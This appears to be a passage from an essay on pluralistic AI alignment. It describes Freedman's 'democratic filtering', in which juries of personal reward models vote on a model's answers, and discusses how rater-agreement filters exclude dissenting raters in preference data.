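Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a procedure called democratic filtering. The name suggests a vote on which preference data to keep, but the vote is about which of a model's possible answers to give. It works as follows:

1. From many people's comparisons, learn a small set of shared scoring functions. Each person's reward model is a weighted sum of these, so a few numbers describe what that person values.
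2. When a user asks something, have the language model write several different answers.
3. Select a jury of personal reward models. Each one ranks the answers, and a voting rule picks the winner.
4. As society's values change, collect a few comparisons from new people, work out their weights, and add them to the pool of jurors.

The last step points to another danger of agreement filters. A project that tests new raters against old labels would tend to reject people whose values have changed since the labels were made, and this procedure depends on those people.

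Freedman tested the idea on simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with different weights on six values, such as care, equality and respect for authority. Juries of 30 voted on answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules usually picked the same answer. With a mixed jury, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. On marriage, two rules most often chose the sixteenth-century jury's favorite, while the other two, including the Borda count, most often chose the twentieth-century jury's favorite. Ordinary reward model training implicitly follows the Borda count.

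Freedman wrote the centuries' values by hand, so the experiment shows that the voting rule can matter but provides little evidence about real people. Like jury learning, the procedure lets outsiders see whose views decide the outcome. They could also ask what would have happened under another voting rule.

The procedure depends on comparisons from dissenters, linked to the people who made them. If an agreement filter ran first, the jury would be made up of people who think alike. Even with dissenters on the jury, a vote doesn't guarantee that a minority ever wins. If a jury of 30 reflected the ten-rater example, 24 members would favor the refusal and six the direct answer. The six would lose on every contested item with only those two options, just as they do when a project keeps only the majority label.

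### What changes once the task is declared

Many of the conflicts between agreement and pluralism disappear once a project states what it is asking raters to do. If the pet item tests whether raters can apply a published policy, a vote for the list is a mistake, and arguments for the list belong in the debate over the policy. If the project is collecting opinions, the same vote is a valid result. In that case, quality control can rely on gold items and repeated items.

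Other conflicts remain whatever a project declares. A project that removes people for holding unusual views can't claim to know how common those views are, and it can't present raters chosen for their agreement with the company as representatives of the public. A chatbot that receives the pet question also has to give some answer. An Overton-pluralistic response may satisfy people who want different explanations, and steering may help those who want different styles, but someone who thinks the model should never list punishments will object if other users can get the list. Better data can show how many people object and why, but it can't satisfy both sides.

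Real preference data also mixes several tasks in one judgment. A rater who picks the response that declines may be reacting to the other response's error about dogs, to its tone, or to the policy. Coyne recommends separating such dimensions and treating each according to the raters' role in it. For the pet item, that would mean asking whether either response contains a factual error, whether either breaks the policy, and which one the rater would rather have received. The project could check the answers about facts and policy against experts, the written rule or other raters. A low agreement score on the preference question would not be a reason to remove anyone.
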